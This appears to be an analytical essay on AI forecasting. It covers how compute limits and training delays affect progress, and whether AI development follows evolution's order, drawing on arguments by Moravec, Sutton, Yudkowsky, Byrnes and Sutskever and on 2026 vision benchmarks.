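Agents that help with only part of the work may produce a short burst of progress. Suppose that two processes each account for half the compute in a training run, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls by 45 per cent. Further improvements to the same process can save at most another 5 per cent of the original total, so progress will stall until someone improves the other process.

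Chip restrictions test more directly whether progress in algorithms depends on compute. In November 2026, a US rule began restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost overseas compute entirely. Moonshot evidently doesn't expect its researchers to make up for the missing chips with better algorithms. But this is a forecast from unnamed sources, and releases could slow because final training runs take longer, even if research continues at the same pace.

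Moonshot's competitor Z.AI provides some evidence that better design can save compute. It released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let the model match ones with two to three trillion. Z.AI has also fallen behind schedule with a larger model. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Chinese developers may therefore be losing some of their ability to copy stronger models, as well as some of their compute.

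Delaying one training run could slow AI progress much less than losing compute altogether. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks while other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

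Other restrictions have much larger effects in the group's estimates:

- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that moving compute away from capabilities research, with a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.
- Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to study a rule that companies must wait 60 days before using each new model for research. It delayed superintelligence by about four months. The effect was limited because researchers could carry on with the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

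These estimates suggest that progress depends more on the compute available for research than on the date of any one training run. But they come from models built on assumptions about how well people, AI systems and compute can replace one another, so they can't be used to test those assumptions. Moonshot could provide a better test. If it lost half its compute but took much less than twice as long to make the same progress, its researchers would have made up for some of the missing chips.

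## Has AI developed in evolution's order, and what do forecasters infer?

AI has not developed in evolution's order. It acquired language and mathematics early but still lags in fine visual perception and learning on the job, abilities that animals had long before hominins existed. This undermines the idea that AI must become like an animal before it can reason like a person. It also changes what human evolution implies about the last steps in AI progress, because hominins may have inherited the abilities AI still lacks.

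### Perception first, reasoning last

In the 1980s, the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks made an earlier version of the argument from evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for more than 500 million years, while abstract reasoning is recent even within hominin history. Moravec and Brooks inferred that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning should be fairly simple for a system that already has them.

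Moravec's claim was mainly about difficulty. Computers could do well at board games and formal problems but couldn't see or move as well as a small child, and he explained this by how long evolution had worked on each skill. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Brooks was more concerned with order. He thought researchers should start with simple robots that could cope with the real world and then add to them, much as evolution had. On Moravec's view, AI can master mathematics while it still struggles to see, but Brooks's view implies that AI that starts with language and mathematics has skipped the real-world skills it should have been built on.

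The time a capability took to evolve is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Simple eyes were useful from the start, and selection kept improving them because sharper sight helped animals survive, so much of the time vision took to evolve went into refinement. Human reasoning has been refined far less, so a machine may not need to reason very well to match us. Moravec's paradox may arise partly because humans are good at perception and poor at mathematics, which gives machines a higher standard to match in perception.

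### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), holds a modern version of this view. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "a small veneer on the surface". For Sutton, intelligence means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting to get more reward. Squirrels learn this way, whereas language models learn from records of what people have said.

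Patel replied that to explain semiconductors and Moon landings, we need to know what makes humans different. He cited Joseph Henrich's work on culture. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. Patel also said that AI systems can solve hard mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do, but that unlike all mammals, they don't keep learning throughout life.

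Sutton returned to the subject in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, after founding the company Oak Lab with Javed, his former student. When the interviewer objected that squirrels can't prove theorems, Sutton answered with Moravec's paradox. He now put language at 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence, more than a veneer, and called large language models an amazing breakthrough that nobody had anticipated.

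Sutton also explained why mathematics might come early. In Go or a formal proof, the program already has the rules, so it can calculate where each step leads. An animal has to learn how its world works and then plan with what it has learned. Sutton said no AI system does this, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero looks like one, since it learned to plan in Go and video games without being given their rules, but those games are far simpler than a squirrel's environment.

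### The *Homo erectus* prediction

In 2013, Yudkowsky expected that engineers who could build a *Homo erectus* mind would need little more time to build a human one. He compared human intelligence to icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, and thought it would be very surprising if engineers could make the cake but then got stuck on the icing.

If he turned out to be wrong, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* at most tasks "without building anything remotely like an actual Homo erectus", using methods that didn't extend to everything modern humans can do. He cited chess programs as a precedent, because they beat people with methods that don't help with anything else.

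That exception describes today's AI fairly well. Language models can do many things that *Homo erectus* couldn't, and nobody built them by assembling the parts of an animal's brain. The prediction therefore remains untested. To test it, we would have to decide in advance what counts as a *Homo erectus* mind. One option is a system that learns unfamiliar practical tasks from its own experience as quickly as an ape does. If developers had such a system and still needed several decades to reach human level, Yudkowsky's prediction would be wrong.

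In another footnote he suggested a different route, in which an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be unusually good at programming and could then improve itself to human level. This is closer to what has happened, since AI agents write code and do some research on algorithms while remaining weak at things most people find easy. But this route depends on AI doing research, so we can infer little about how long it would take from the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains.

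### What AI learned first

The table compares when some of these abilities appeared in animals and in AI.

| Ability | In evolution | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | More than 500 million years ago | Rapid gains in recognising objects in the 2010s; finer judgements still unreliable |
| Learning throughout life | Before hominins; all mammals have it | Most models' parameters stay fixed during use |
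| Language | Hominins only | Fluent writing by about 2020 |
| Advanced mathematics | Last few thousand years, through culture | Famous open problems settled by 2026 |

The order in which AI has developed only partly reverses evolution's. Neural networks could name the objects in a photograph several years before they could write a coherent page. But tasks that require precise vision, such as counting overlapping objects or following a line, are still difficult for them.

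In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) contrast such failures with AI's recent successes in mathematics, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. Four people tried one question from each group, and the researchers kept a group only if at least three answered correctly.

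They then gave the exam to 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, while individual people averaged 91 per cent on the questions they saw. The same five models succeeded on an average of only 86 per cent of groups when they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). This share is high partly because 58 per cent of the exam questions included an image. Even so, the error rate must have been at least about twice as high on questions with images as on those without.

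People and models also found different subjects hard:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and step-by-step procedures | 76% | 98% |
| Vision | 84% | 83% |

Kelly and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because people answered a larger set of questions, but the order within each column is still useful. Across 19 narrower subjects, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' worst subjects. This is what Moravec would have expected. But people had no calculators, which partly explains their mistakes in arithmetic. The researchers had also chosen questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so we can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks.

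Other tests from 2026 have found similar weaknesses:

- In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 62 per cent of counting questions on every one of three attempts. That was before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, which came first in 11 of the 21 abilities tested.
- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. It attributed 53 per cent to perception, 41 per cent to inferring something that the image didn't show directly, and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning.
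- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks that require looking around an image repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. The best of six models solved 9 of 85 tasks, while three people averaged 96 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all six.

All of these test seeing rather than movement, so they cover only half of what Moravec and Brooks had in mind.

### Does the record refute the analogy?

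AI didn't need a squirrel's abilities before it could write essays or prove theorems, so the claim about order is wrong. A defender of Brooks could say that language models learned their reasoning from people, who did have those abilities. Such abilities may have been necessary for intelligence to first arise on Earth, but the forecast is still wrong, because developers could build models that learned from people.

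AI seems to have developed first where data and feedback were plentiful. People had already written an enormous amount of text, which contains much of the cultural knowledge that Pope's argument is about. Mathematics offers clear feedback because a computer can check formal proofs. There is no comparable record of everything an animal sees, does and learns over its life. This supports the reply to the argument for quick last steps.

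It also changes which part of evolutionary history is relevant. If Sutton is right that AI mainly lacks the ability to keep learning from experience, the six million years since the split from chimpanzees don't show how hard that ability is to build, because hominins inherited it. The relevant period would be the 99 per cent of the history of nervous systems that came before the split. Anyone who treats evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty would then have to predict that the last steps in AI development will be slow.

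That prediction would be no more reliable than the original one. Vision is an ancient ability, but AI has been improving at it quickly. Kelly and colleagues report how often each model got every answer right in a group of vision questions. That rate rose from 31 to 62 per cent between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Anthropic's Claude Fable, and from 74 to 90 per cent between the original version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and version 6.2.

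More computation at the time of answering helped much less in vision than in mathematics. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used its low reasoning setting instead of its high one, its consistency fell from 98 to 55 per cent in mathematics but only from 70 to 67 per cent in vision. The large gains in vision between versions must therefore have come mostly from changes to the models themselves, though the scores don't show whether those changes were in architecture, scale or training data.

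### Can language models learn on the job?

Learning during use is harder to assess because researchers disagree about whether language models can do it. If developers update a model's parameters one example at a time, the model tends to lose much of what it had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in large batches. This method doesn't let one person teach their own copy something specific.

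Sutton thinks the problem is "totally curable". He would give each connection its own learning speed, so that most connections hardly change when a new example arrives, and would keep adding randomly connected units so that the network can keep forming new ideas. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way, and that it would perform worse than existing models at first. He argues that large companies can't accept this because they depend on their current products, though he has an interest in saying so, as the founder of a company that is taking the new approach. Evolution has the same difficulty producing a wheel, because the intermediate stages would work worse than the limbs an animal already has.

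Researchers at Anthropic have been more optimistic about existing methods. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In their interview that year, Sutton and Javed still described continual learning as an unsolved problem in algorithms.

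### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes draws the most extreme conclusion from the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that AI still lacks a "simple(ish) core of intelligence":

1. The human cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm. It has about 100 million similar units and starts life with random connections.
2. The instructions for it fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, so the algorithm can't be very complicated.
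3. This one design learned farming, science and rocketry, although it evolved for none of them.
4. Language models don't have the algorithm, and no amount of scaling or extra training will give it to them.
5. Once researchers find it, copies of the resulting AI will be able to master new fields by themselves, as people do.

Byrnes guesses that between 0 and 30 person-years of research will separate the algorithm's first impressive results from superintelligence (AI much better than people at essentially every intellectual task). That would take at most two years, and possibly no time if a single training run went from one to the other. By his account, the figure for the same gap in the scenario *AI 2027* is millions of person-years. He also thinks that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level ability.

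His reason is that such a system could not get its early results by imitating people. Language models became useful quickly by copying human text, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go entirely by playing itself. Anything that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would probably have kept it from doing useful intellectual work too. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he adds that if a language model did learn continually, the ability would come from a program that kept retraining it, not from imitation.

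Chimpanzees pose a difficulty for Byrnes because their cortex is built on much the same plan as ours, but they have never developed science. The cortex's basic algorithm is therefore not enough without greater scale, longer learning, culture or some further change in design. Engineers could supply scale and training time quickly, which would fit his forecast. But if humans needed a change in design, researchers who found the basic algorithm might only be able to build an AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee.

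Another critic questioned whether the right algorithm would achieve much without years of teaching, since nobody raised without other people has become a brilliant problem-solver. Byrnes replied that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. This is good evidence that the brain does more than imitate. But those children could communicate with one another, so their case doesn't show what an isolated learner could do.

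### Would weaker versions come first?

Critics of Byrnes's forecast expect any new kind of AI to work badly before it works well. One argued that it would first become useful in enormous computing clusters, because early versions would be inefficient. On this view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card, someone would have used far more computing power to train a system that automated much of AI research. The critic added that developers could combine an early version with language models, making the transition smoother. The same critic noted that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. Thirty pages might be enough to explain how a modern language model works, but researchers took many years to develop one.

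Game-playing programs give a rough idea of how much compute it takes to go from skilled to superhuman performance. The critic estimated that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human Go ability with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a level far beyond the best human, 7.5 standard deviations above it, would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. The critic expected slower gains in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the top of the human range. If that rate applied throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

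The speed of such a climb depends on where it starts. If the new algorithm first reached the level of a skilled person on one graphics card, a company with 100,000 chips could give it 40,000 times the compute almost immediately. If it first reached that level on the largest cluster in the world, and the compute available to developers tripled every year, the same increase would take nearly ten years. Better algorithms could shorten that time. The disagreement over takeoff is therefore largely about how efficient the first useful version will be.

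Critics also used evolution to argue against Byrnes. Evolution found the brain's algorithm step by step, so if that algorithm contains, say, 20 separate innovations, most of them must have helped animals before the rest existed. Researchers should then expect partial versions to be useful too, and might need a long time to find all 20.

This is a reasonable argument for gradual progress, but a single innovation could still have provided most of the benefit, and researchers might not rediscover the parts in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of simpler machines that all worked, but someone copying a finished engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes also replies that an early version could be useful to a mouse and still be much less impressive than a language model, so nobody would pay it much attention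 until it was nearly complete.

### Sutskever and new ways to scale

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made a more modest point about hominins in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He showed a graph of brain mass against body mass, on which hominins follow a steeper line than mammals in general. He presented this as a biological precedent for finding a different way to scale, at a time when developers were running short of new internet text for training.

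Brain mass rose more steeply with body mass in hominin evolution than it does across mammals. Across mammals, brain mass is roughly proportional to body mass to the power of 0.75, so an animal with a 50 per cent larger body would have a brain about 36 per cent larger. If hominin bodies grew by 50 per cent while their brains tripled, the exponent would be about 2.7.

But the graph shows only that hominins devoted more of their bodies to brains, which richer food and a greater benefit from thinking could explain. It doesn't show that they got more ability from each unit of brain. The dense packing of neurons in primates is a better biological precedent for a new way to scale, but it evolved long before hominins. The transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute, is an even closer precedent from within AI. Sutskever's conclusion is plausible, but hominins add little support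 for it.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever made a more specific forecast, describing 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expecting an age of research from 2026, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He thought making AI systems another 100 times larger would make a difference but not transform what they could do. At a threefold increase per year, a hundredfold increase would take about four years, so this remains untested. AI has nonetheless transformed research mathematics within one year. Either new methods mattered a great deal, as he expected, or a much smaller increase in size was enough.

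### What would settle the disagreement?

The forecasts differ most about what will happen before AI reaches superintelligence.

| Forecaster | What he or they expect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Systems that learn from their own experience will overtake language models | Language models still lead |
| Yudkowsky | A short step from a *Homo erectus* mind to a human one | Nobody has built a *Homo erectus* mind |
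| Byrnes | Language models will never reach superintelligence; a brain-like algorithm will, soon after its first impressive results | Language models keep improving; no brain-like rival has overtaken them |
| Byrnes's critics | Weaker and more expensive versions of any new approach will appear first | No clear test yet |
| Sutskever | New methods will matter more than scaling alone | Large gains, from a mixture of causes |

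The successes in mathematics count against one part of Byrnes's view. He expected language models to remain research tools, like programming software or a search engine, rather than become independent researchers. He had also used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, as an example of how a problem can resist decades of effort even if its solution turns out to be simple. Its proof with AI in November 2026 is consistent with that point, since the problem had been open since 1859. But the proof makes it more likely that AI systems will help find whatever algorithm is missing.

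His main forecast is much harder to test, because he expects the new algorithm to look unimportant until shortly before superintelligence. He would therefore expect to see no brain-like rival to language models yet, but we would also see none if no such algorithm were needed. Language models could prove him wrong sooner. He says, for example, that they will never start a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If they did, his claim that they lack the core of intelligence would be very hard to defend. If a new algorithm did appear, the size of the computer it first needed would be the best early evidence about whether he or his critics were right.
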